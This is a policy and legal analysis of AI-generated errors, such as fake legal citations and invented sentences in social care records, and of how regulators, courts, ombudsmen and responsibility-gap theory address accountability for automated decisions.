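The database belongs to Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher. He includes court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, along with some where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. He does not try to count every fake citation. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90 per cent of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

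Cases of fake citations multiplied after an American court fined two lawyers and their firm in the widely reported Mata v Avianca in 2023. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the fine failed to deter others, because AI use was probably rising too. If lawyers filed ten times as many AI-assisted documents and courts found five times as many fakes, the error rate would have halved. The real rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

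The count has recently fallen, according to Robert, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Sanctions may have contributed, but Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* (UA.News), which relays a report in *Nature*, supports his explanation, though the underlying analysis was a blog post without peer review. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a warning that the risks in litigation now extend beyond invented material, so some of the fall could reflect errors that are harder to find.

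Some of it may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Since the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, he seems to have added about 230 older decisions since then. The difference between the second and third quarters is only 59.

The number of recorded British cases of AI-hallucinated or fake citations is still rising. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in late October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier in his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. The dates show when he added the incidents, which may be some time after they happened. People without a lawyer account for 64 per cent of the incidents, and lawyers and their firms for 18 per cent.

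People who represent themselves have no professional licence to lose, so comparing them with lawyers gives a rough test of whether the threat of discipline makes lawyers more careful. If it does, lawyers' share of the cases should fall. Vaquill AI counted 207 American entries involving lawyers in 2025, and Legal Reader gives 526 American cases for that year, so lawyers were involved in about 39 per cent. For 2026 up to mid-October, Vaquill AI's figures imply 361 out of roughly 900, or about 40 per cent. The comparison shows no sign of deterrence, but it can't rule it out, because the counts date from different months, courts can penalise both groups, and lawyers may have taken up AI faster.

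Some lawyers were evidently not deterred. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a judge referred a lawyer to a grievance committee in September 2025, then in June 2026 found signs of AI fabrication in nearly all the motions the same side had filed since. Cases like this attract attention because they are extreme, and lawyers who started checking their citations would not appear in the database.

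Discipline might do more to encourage honesty after a mistake. In Fletcher, the appeals court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The English judges also listed an immediate, full and truthful explanation among the factors they would consider.

Social work needs that honesty even more, because errors in care records rarely come to light in other ways. But a social worker who reports that she missed a false sentence written by an AI tool may help her council fix the tool while also giving her regulator a case against her. Social Work England could reduce that conflict by stating in its guidance that promptly reporting an AI error will count in the social worker's favour.

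## What state regulators, ombudsmen and courts can see and correct

Social Work England can act on a false sentence in a care record only by asking whether the person who signed it is fit to practise. State regulators, ombudsmen and courts can act on the same sentence without blaming any individual, because their powers are over organisations, products and decisions. Together they could get the council to correct Mrs Khan's file, check other people's files and change how it uses the note-taker. But they are further from her conversation with the social worker than anyone inside the council, and most wait for somebody to bring them a problem.

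### What each body can do

The examples in this table are English, except for the AI Act authorities, which EU countries appoint to enforce the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Body | What starts an inquiry | Evidence it can compel | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (Information Commissioner's Office) | A complaint, a reported data breach or its own decision | Documents, answers to questions, access to premises | Changes to how an organisation uses personal data, or an end to that use; fines |
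| AI Act authorities | A complaint, a report of a serious incident or their own monitoring | Technical documents, data and, under strict conditions, source code | Correction or withdrawal of a system; fines |
| Care inspectorate (Care Quality Commission) | A planned assessment, or concerns from staff or the public | Records and documents; entry to care providers' premises | Conditions on a care provider's registration, or its removal; for councils, mainly published ratings |
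| Ombudsman (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman) | A complaint, normally after the council has had a chance to answer it | Documents and witnesses, much as the High Court can | Nothing, but it recommends apologies, payments and changes |
| Courts | A claim by someone affected, often with a short time limit | Documents and evidence from the parties | Cancellation of an unlawful decision, a fresh decision, sometimes compensation |

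Councils usually accept the ombudsman's recommendations. An ombudsman can also examine a whole system, as Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman did with the aged care algorithm. No regulator, ombudsman or court can make a council produce a transcript that the provider deleted after 90 days.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and adult social care in England. Its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) explains that CQC checks whether care is safe and well run, and does not assess or approve specific technologies. The regulations it uses apply whether or not a provider uses AI. The good governance regulation covers risk management and the monitoring of outputs, so an inspector could ask a hospital how many errors its staff had found in AI drafts. An inspector who read only finished notes would have the same problem as a supervisor, with less time to review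 them.

The CQC uses "human oversight" to mean that providers continuously monitor and evaluate AI's outputs and processes, which is more demanding than having someone sign each draft. The CQC also acknowledges that oversight can add to staff workload, so its inspectors have good reason to ask how much time staff have for checking. In May 2026, however, it was still working out how AI should affect its registration, assessment and enforcement work.

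A separate regulator covers AI that counts as a medical device. An AI note-taker for social care probably doesn't count as one, so a council may be the first public body to test it.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

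An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

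The Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It held that a "decision" can include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the third condition, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA's score was therefore itself an automated decision where a bank "draws strongly" on it.

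The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

According to CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press summary, the judgment prohibits credit scoring in principle where clients give it "a determining role", rather than banning it altogether. The German court had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

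The judgment is valuable to people who use public services because the Court looked at what happens in practice, regardless of who signs the decision letter. But the Court did not say how strongly a human decision-maker must rely on a score for the judgment to apply. Reliance in "almost all cases" is an easy example. Allegheny's call workers investigated 66 per cent of the families that carried the strongest label, which would be a much harder case. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals overruled the AI nearly half the time, yet their decisions still reflected its bias against women. A tool like that might well fall outside the judgment, despite its discriminatory effect.

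An individual complainant would also struggle to prove reliance on the score, because she knows only what happened to her, while the bank or council has the figures on how often its staff depart from it.

The courts were slow, too. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she complained. Her case then had to go back to the German court. SCHUFA said it had already erased the score by that time.

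OQ did win on how far courts can review regulators' decisions. SCHUFA had argued that a court should check only whether the authority had handled her complaint properly, but the CJEU held that courts must be able to review the authority's decision in full. A complainant can therefore challenge an authority that gets the substance wrong. English complainants have less protection, because the Court of Appeal decided in 2023 that the Information Commissioner need not reach a conclusion on the merits of every complaint.

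### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK left the EU, so British courts don't have to follow it. Parliament has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person. The new rules have applied in full since 5 February 2026.

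*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation can now let a computer make significant decisions on most legal grounds, but it must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including health data, so they would apply to most automated decisions about care.

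LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils written with the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a separate compliance task. If a social worker's review of an AI recommendation counts as meaningful, the decision is not solely automated, and the client loses the specific rights that come with such decisions, including the right to obtain human intervention. A careless review that only just counts as meaningful could therefore leave the client worse off than no review, although other duties of public bodies would still protect them.

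A lot therefore depends on what "meaningful" means. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which the 2025 Act turns into an Information Commission, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
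- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because a decision that nobody checks has no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't make someone a reviewer. Organisations should also record how a person was involved.

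The ICO's criteria cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They don't mention how much time the reviewer has or whether her manager wants her to agree with the AI, but the list is not exhaustive, so the ICO could still consider both. If the invented council used AI to set care budgets and its supervisors read 5 per cent of files, their checks could not make human involvement in the other 95 per cent of decisions meaningful, and the council would have to rely on its social workers for that.

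Its note-taker would probably fall outside these rules. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely to have a significant effect in most cases. A summary that determines someone's level of care might be different. Either way, the ordinary duty to keep personal data accurate applies, and Mrs Khan could use it to have the false sentence corrected if she found out it was there.

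The ICO has not yet settled its guidance on automated decision-making. Its consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the old version stays available until the new one is final (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expects the final version later in the year, ahead of a statutory code of practice on AI (*AI and recruitment*).

Ministers could also change the test, because the Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular cases. These regulations could protect people from token reviews or make such reviews lawful. The Act already has a weaker test for the intelligence services, which is met if the process gives a person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if they don't use it.

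The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as decision support.

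Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, and hiring differs from social care. But the inquiry shows why regulators shouldn't rely on an organisation's own description of its tool. It also shows the value of investigating without waiting for a complaint, because a rejected applicant would rarely know enough to make one.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and also regulates how organisations use them. Its main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems.

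| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign capable overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and act on risks |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services and some other deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the AI's role in a decision to a person adversely affected by it |

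The high-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet safety laws, such as medical devices. Some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people. An algorithm that sets a person's benefit would normally be high-risk, while a tool that only transcribes a meeting probably would not.

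Human oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits and, according to *Article 14* on another legal site, to remain aware of automation bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy part of this duty, but the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that a warning alone would make people correct more errors.

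The European Commission's *Article 26* deals more directly with working conditions. It requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A council that trained its staff well but gave them no time to check could reasonably be accused of failing to support them. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend the system and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authority. It must also report serious incidents, so the authorities should not have to rely on complaints alone.

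Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. In the invented case, Mrs Khan's daughter found the false sentence after eight months. If the note-taker were a high-risk system and the council kept its logs for only the minimum period, the logs would be gone by then. The council would have to judge whether six months was appropriate for care records that people may not read for years.

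Article 27 involves the authorities before anything has gone wrong. The duty to assess risks falls on public bodies and private organisations providing public services, among others (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). According to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the assessment should identify measures to take if a risk materialises, such as oversight and complaints arrangements, and the deployer should then notify the authority. The authority would at least learn that the system exists, but it would still depend on the deployer's own view of the risks.

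Article 86 helps when a human makes the final decision but relies on AI. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people affected by such a decision can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc notes that the right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, and only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, doesn't already provide it. People need to know that AI was involved before they can use the right, so Article 26 also requires deployers to inform them when a listed high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them.

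None of this is yet evidence of better oversight. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July. Duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amended law, reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support.

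### Tools that only select cases

Agencies often defend an algorithm by saying that it only selects cases and staff make the decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, says this about a machine-learning model it is testing in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps identify claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which look for incorrect payments, and a member of staff always decides the outcome.

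That is a safeguard against wrongly stopping someone's benefit, but it doesn't help people who have to go through a review to prove that their claim was correct. Claimants may have to send in bank statements and answer questions about them, and those who don't respond can lose their payments. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21 per cent of reviews identify payment errors.

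The 21 per cent figure is for the review programme, not the new model, but it is the best argument for trying the model. At that rate, the department must review 10,000 claims to find 2,100 errors, and it finds nothing wrong in the other 7,900. If better selection doubled the rate, the department could find the same number of errors in 5,000 reviews, and only 2,900 people would be reviewed without an error being found. The department says that reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, so it is unlikely to stop them.

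Fewer reviews could still be unfair if they fell mainly on particular groups. The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Good decisions by staff don't solve this. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, and 5 per cent of claims in each group contain an error. The model selects 1,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B, but is no better than chance at choosing within each group. Staff then decide every case correctly.

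| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 500 | 500 |
| People reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors found | 50 | 100 |
| People reviewed whose claims were correct | 950 | 1,900 |

Twice as many people in group B go through a pointless review. The department also records twice as many errors in group B, although the groups are equally accurate. If the department trains its next model on a simple count of errors found, that model may select even more people from group B.

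New York City's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, has used a similar defence since it began scoring families in 2018. Defector, an American news site, reports that the agency now has six algorithms and sees no need for public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. The original model, based on cases from 2013 and 2014, uses 279 variables to predict severe harm to a child. The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and any previous involvement with the agency, even if it found no abuse or neglect. An unfounded investigation can therefore help bring a family more attention later.

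An internal audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to genuine differences between groups and partly to bias. Defector, which is strongly critical of the whole system, reports that Black and Latino families accounted for 82 per cent of investigations in 2024 but 48 per cent of the city's population. These figures don't show how much the algorithms have added to the disparity, and Defector notes that such disparities existed before the agency used AI.

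The agency receives more than 65,000 hotline calls a year and has to decide which cases need attention first. An algorithm may harm families by directing investigators to the wrong homes, but choosing cases at random may harm children. The defence that an algorithm "only prioritises" cases is open to objection because outsiders can't tell which harm is greater. City law requires annual disclosures about the algorithms, but these lack detail on the training data and how caseworkers use the scores.

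In British law, a system that only selects or prioritises people may still count as automated decision-making. The order in which a hospital sees patients, for example, can matter as much as the treatment. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a hospital that uses a system's predictions of urgency to triage incoming patients without meaningful human involvement is engaged in automated decision-making, even though a doctor will eventually treat them.

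The same reasoning might apply to a benefits review, which could involve two decisions, one to open the review and one about the payment. The person who makes the second may have had no part in the first. The ICO warns that organisations can misjudge human involvement if they misidentify the actual decision. The department could reply that a request for information is much less serious than a delay in emergency care. That is plausible for a claimant who has tidy records and banks on her phone, but less so for one who is seriously ill. The ICO accepts that a decision with little effect on most people can have a significant effect on those at risk.

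If an official considered each claim before a review began and could reject the model's suggestion, the department would probably have a stronger legal position and some people could avoid a needless review.

### How much the state knows

Regulators can use these powers only if they know which tools organisations have. In March 2026, England's Department for Education asked councils and other organisations about AI in children's social care. The department admitted in *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (2026) that it had "limited information" on how they were using such tools in practice, even though children's services are among the most closely inspected in the country.

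The call for evidence, which closed on 1 May, covered suppliers, costs, benefits, ethical checks and evaluations, including whether a tool's provider had carried out the evaluation. It also covered whether organisations had dropped any tools after a pilot, which could be very useful for other councils to know. No question was directly about how many errors staff had found in AI drafts or how many complaints families had made, though a council that had done an evaluation could mention errors when describing it. Replying was voluntary, so councils that had paid little attention to their tools could choose not to.

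A public register could give regulators and the public a more regular source of information. Britain has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish what a tool does and who is responsible for it. The government requires this of central departments and some of the national bodies attached to them, but councils can choose whether to take part. A council's AI note-taker may therefore be missing from the register even if every social worker there uses it, so the lack of an entry is poor evidence that a council doesn't use AI.

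Central departments can also withhold details. The DWP says some of its selection criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. This is sensible, since a published list of warning signs would help people avoid triggering them. But the department could publish how often it reviews each group of claimants, and how often it finds an error, without revealing the criteria. An outside researcher would learn much more about fairness from those figures than from a general description of the model.

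Even a partial register is unusual. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions using data up to September 2025. Fewer than one in five required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

### How many errors become complaints

Where there is no register or audit to consult, complaints are often the main way state bodies learn of errors. In the invented council, social workers miss 9 consequential errors a month, or 108 a year. If 1 in 20 affected people complains, these errors would lead to about 5 complaints a year (108 / 20 = 5.4).

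One in 20 is a guess, and the true figure may be lower. The person has to see the record, recognise the mistake, think it worth pursuing and find out where to complain. Someone with dementia may need help with every step. Organisations must now acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days (National Law Review), but that helps only people who complain.

Of the council's 12,000 assessments a year, one in 111 contains a consequential error, but an estimate based on complaints would be about one in 2,200. The slight understatement of women's needs, which affects 6,000 assessments a year, might produce no complaints.

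The complaints would also go to different places. The ombudsman normally expects people to complain to the council first, so if the council settles four of the five complaints, only one might reach the ombudsman. Another person might go to the ICO because her data were wrong, or to Social Work England because she blamed her social worker. Each body could then see only what looks like an isolated mistake.

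A national body can learn much more by pooling complaints. If the 85 councils that the Ada Lovelace Institute counted using AI note-takers all had the same error rate as this one, they would put 9,180 consequential errors into records each year and receive about 459 complaints. If errors were twice as common in records about women, and women and men were equally likely to complain, about 306 complaints would concern women and 153 would concern men. A single council would receive about four complaints concerning women and two concerning men, a difference it could easily attribute to chance.

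An ombudsman or regulator who saw all 459 would have good reason to investigate the tool. But someone would need to record which tool had drafted each assessment, and Mrs Khan's daughter may not know that AI wrote any of it.

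## Where accountability gaps open

Each body that hears a complaint about Mrs Khan's record could handle its part properly without anyone finding out why the note-taker wrongly recorded that she had suicidal thoughts. Whether this is an accountability gap depends on who could have prevented the error and who now has to answer for it.

### What counts as a gap

An accountability gap opens when nobody who had the power to prevent a harm can be made to explain it and put it right, whether by a court, a council committee or anyone else.

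Suppose an AI note-taker describes women's needs too mildly, and some women get less care as a result. The provider could have changed the model, but the women can't make the provider explain anything. Their social workers have to explain each assessment, but none of them could have seen the problem from their own caseload. If the council had no means of testing the tool either, there is an accountability gap, even though dozens of people were involved.

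If Mrs Khan falls a week after an accurate assessment and a sensible care plan, the fall may be a misfortune that nobody has to answer for. People also accept that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions, a comparison that Simpson and Müller have applied to AI. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A failure to account for an invented sentence in a care record is unlikely to be one of them, because the client gains nothing from leaving the sentence unexplained.

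A council can explain and correct an error that broke no law, so a lack of legal liability doesn't prove an accountability gap.

Whether anyone was punished is also a poor test of whether there is an accountability gap. An inquiry that is still running has not yet left one, and an inquiry that hears a full explanation may reasonably decide that nobody deserves a penalty. But a council that disciplines a social worker for a fault she couldn't have noticed still leaves the gap open.

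### Too many hands or too little control

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described part of the problem long before councils had AI. In what he called the problem of many hands, so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He preferred to ask what each official caused, whether they acted willingly, and how good their excuses are. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility.

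In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) objects to blaming only the organisation because its members are then all equally to blame or all excused, whatever they did. He also suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "the harm that AI has done in social care", but somebody decided to launch an AI note-taker without comparing any of its drafts with recordings.

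Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can be responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer normally passes control to the user along with the instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this arrangement, because neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

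Matthias considers having an expert verify every output of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He objects that if there were an expert for every machine, nobody would need the machine. This objection is weaker for AI note-taking tools, since the social worker is there anyway. In the earlier illustration, a proper check took 25 of the 40 minutes the tool saved, so the council would still save 15 minutes.

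The harder question for Matthias is how much a person needs to predict to be responsible. The invented council can't tell which drafts will contain a consequential error, but it can expect about 30 in every 1,000 to have one. Thompson argues that an official can't plead ignorance of a particular mistake if mistakes of that kind are common enough for any competent official to expect them. A director who knows that language models sometimes invent details can therefore be responsible for how her council checks drafts, even though she could not have foreseen the sentence about Mrs Khan. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that the gap is also a problem of power.

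Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The examples below adapt theirs to service organisations.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everybody took reasonable care, but the tool's error still harmed a client |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis she made with AI |
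| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | A contractor's programmers turned the benefit rules into software, and no committee can question them |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | A manager looks only at the time a tool saves |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies could produce such gaps even without machine learning. AI adds opacity and brings more people into each decision. It also moves discretion from the official who meets the citizen to the programmers and data analysts who design the process. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting one remedy to close all four gaps. For example, a model that explains its outputs won't help much if nobody thinks it is their job to read the explanations.

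Some scholars doubt that there is any special gap. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that people can extend to new technologies. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little, because engineers, testers, regulators and users may all owe the victim an explanation.

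The sceptics are probably right that somebody in a service organisation has nearly always made a decision worth explaining, such as what to buy or how much time to allow for checking. But a person can owe an explanation that nobody can make them give. Mrs Khan's daughter might be owed six explanations and receive none, which for her would be much the same as an accountability gap.

### The argument from signing

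Organisations can make the problem look simpler by relying on a signature. They reason that whoever signs a record answers for it, so a practitioner who signed a record she could have checked answers for the AI's error. Many social workers seem to accept the conclusion, since those the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed took full responsibility for what their tools produced.

The first premise is true if "answers for it" means that she must explain herself. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents may still ask the driver what happened, and it would be callous to reply that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. A social worker who signs a false sentence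 that harms a client meets both conditions.

This doesn't make the social worker blameworthy, or the only person who must answer. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each person's slice shrinks as more people share it. The director who set her caseload may also owe Mrs Khan an explanation, even though the social worker signed.

"The AI's error" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the false sentence in the record or the fault that made the tool produce it. Guidance from Health Education England, formerly the NHS's training body, separates the two. A clinician who can't understand how an algorithm reached a prediction can't reasonably be accountable for the prediction, but may be accountable for a decision she makes with it. Similarly, a social worker can explain why she left a sentence in but not why the model wrote it.

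Whether the second premise is true, that she could have checked the draft, depends on the error and on her working conditions. She could have recognised an invented remark about suicide, but not a slight understatement of women's needs across many cases. If a colleague made the visit and the provider has deleted the recording, she may have nothing to check the draft against. If nobody has told her that these tools invent things, she may look only for spelling mistakes.

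Lack of time is a less obvious excuse, because checking one draft is quick. At 25 minutes each, ten drafts a month take just over four hours to check properly. If her caseload leaves two hours, she can check Mrs Khan's draft or any other, but not all ten. A manager who later looks only at Mrs Khan's file will see an error that was easy to catch.

One reply is that a professional may refuse to sign. This answers the excuse about time well, because the social worker knows that she hasn't checked the draft. By refusing, she also alerts her manager, who can reduce her caseload and can't later claim not to have known. It answers the excuse about training less well, since someone who doesn't know what can go wrong has no reason to refuse.

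Refusing also has drawbacks, some of them for the client. Mrs Khan may have to wait for her care while the social worker and her manager argue about the draft. If the manager ignores every refusal and reassigns the case to someone who will sign, refusing is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

Doctors may face an even harder choice when AI gives advice instead of drafting a note. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, warns that doctors could be accused of negligence if they reject AI advice that turns out to have been appropriate, but could become the obvious target for a claim if they follow bad advice. The warning is quoted by Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm. Medical Protection has an interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the dilemma is plausible. A social worker usually has the third option of discarding the draft and writing the note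 herself, if she has time.

The practitioner must therefore explain why she signed. To blame her as well, the organisation would need to show that she had the time, training and source material to check, or that she knew she lacked them and signed without telling anyone.

#### When the inquiry stops at the signature

An organisation that treats the practitioner's signature as the whole explanation for a failure puts the practitioner in a position that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complicated automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, despite having had little control over the system.

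One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

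Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation, because this leaves out the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what the operators could see and do. Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) give a similar warning about health care in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*.

A crumple zone can hide an accountability gap, because from outside it looks as if somebody has been held accountable. If Mrs Khan's council disciplines her social worker and closes the case, the AI note-taker may produce the same sentence about another client the next day.

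### Five places where gaps open

An accountability gap can open when the person who has to answer for a decision lacks the power to correct it. For example, a housing officer may sign letters telling tenants how much priority they have for a new home. Software calculates the priority, and she can't change it even when she knows it has left out a tenant's wheelchair. If the tenant complains, she can only repeat the result. The Australian government put assessors in a similar position with its aged care algorithm.

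In an opinion article, *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls this kind of arrangement the "oversight fallacy". Officials answer for a system's outputs, although other people made the important choices earlier, when they designed and authorised it. In the housing example, somebody decided how many points a wheelchair is worth, and the tenant needs to be able to question that person.

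Thompson notes that people who knew about a defect in an organisation may not have been able to fix it, and that those who could have fixed it may not have known about it, though often they should have. For example, if nobody logs the errors that social workers delete from an AI tool's drafts, the director who renews the contract sees how much time the tool saved but not the errors it made.

Sometimes each layer assumes that another has checked, whether the layers are in one organisation or several. Suppose a hospital's AI tool drafts a discharge letter that wrongly says a patient can climb stairs. A doctor signs it, expecting the council to make its own assessment. The council's social worker copies the statement because a doctor signed it, and a care agency uses it to plan visits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about chains like this, in which several bodies add to the same data and citizens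 struggle to find out whom to approach about a mistake.

If three people checked the letter independently and each caught 70 per cent of errors, 2.7 per cent would get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If the second and third readers simply trusted the first, 30 per cent would get through, and the file would carry the same three signatures.

A gap can also open when the provider holds evidence that the council can't obtain under the contract. The provider may know which version of the model drafted Mrs Khan's assessment, what instructions the model had, and whether staff at other councils keep deleting the same sentence. Without this evidence, the council can confirm that the record was wrong but can't explain why.

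Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. They think technology developers usually avoid sharing data and engineering details because they fear industrial espionage and want to keep customers dependent on them. These commercial motives are understandable, but withholding the information doesn't help someone whose benefits have stopped.

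A council can enforce its contract with the provider, and regulators can demand documents from the provider if the law covers the tool. Mrs Khan has no such contract, so in practice she would probably have to put her questions to the council.

The council is therefore answerable for the contract as well as the record. A director who agreed to terms that gave the council no access to first drafts could have held out for better ones, and elected members can ask her why she didn't. If she replies that no provider offered better terms, the council may have had little bargaining power on its own, and would have more if it bought tools jointly with other councils.

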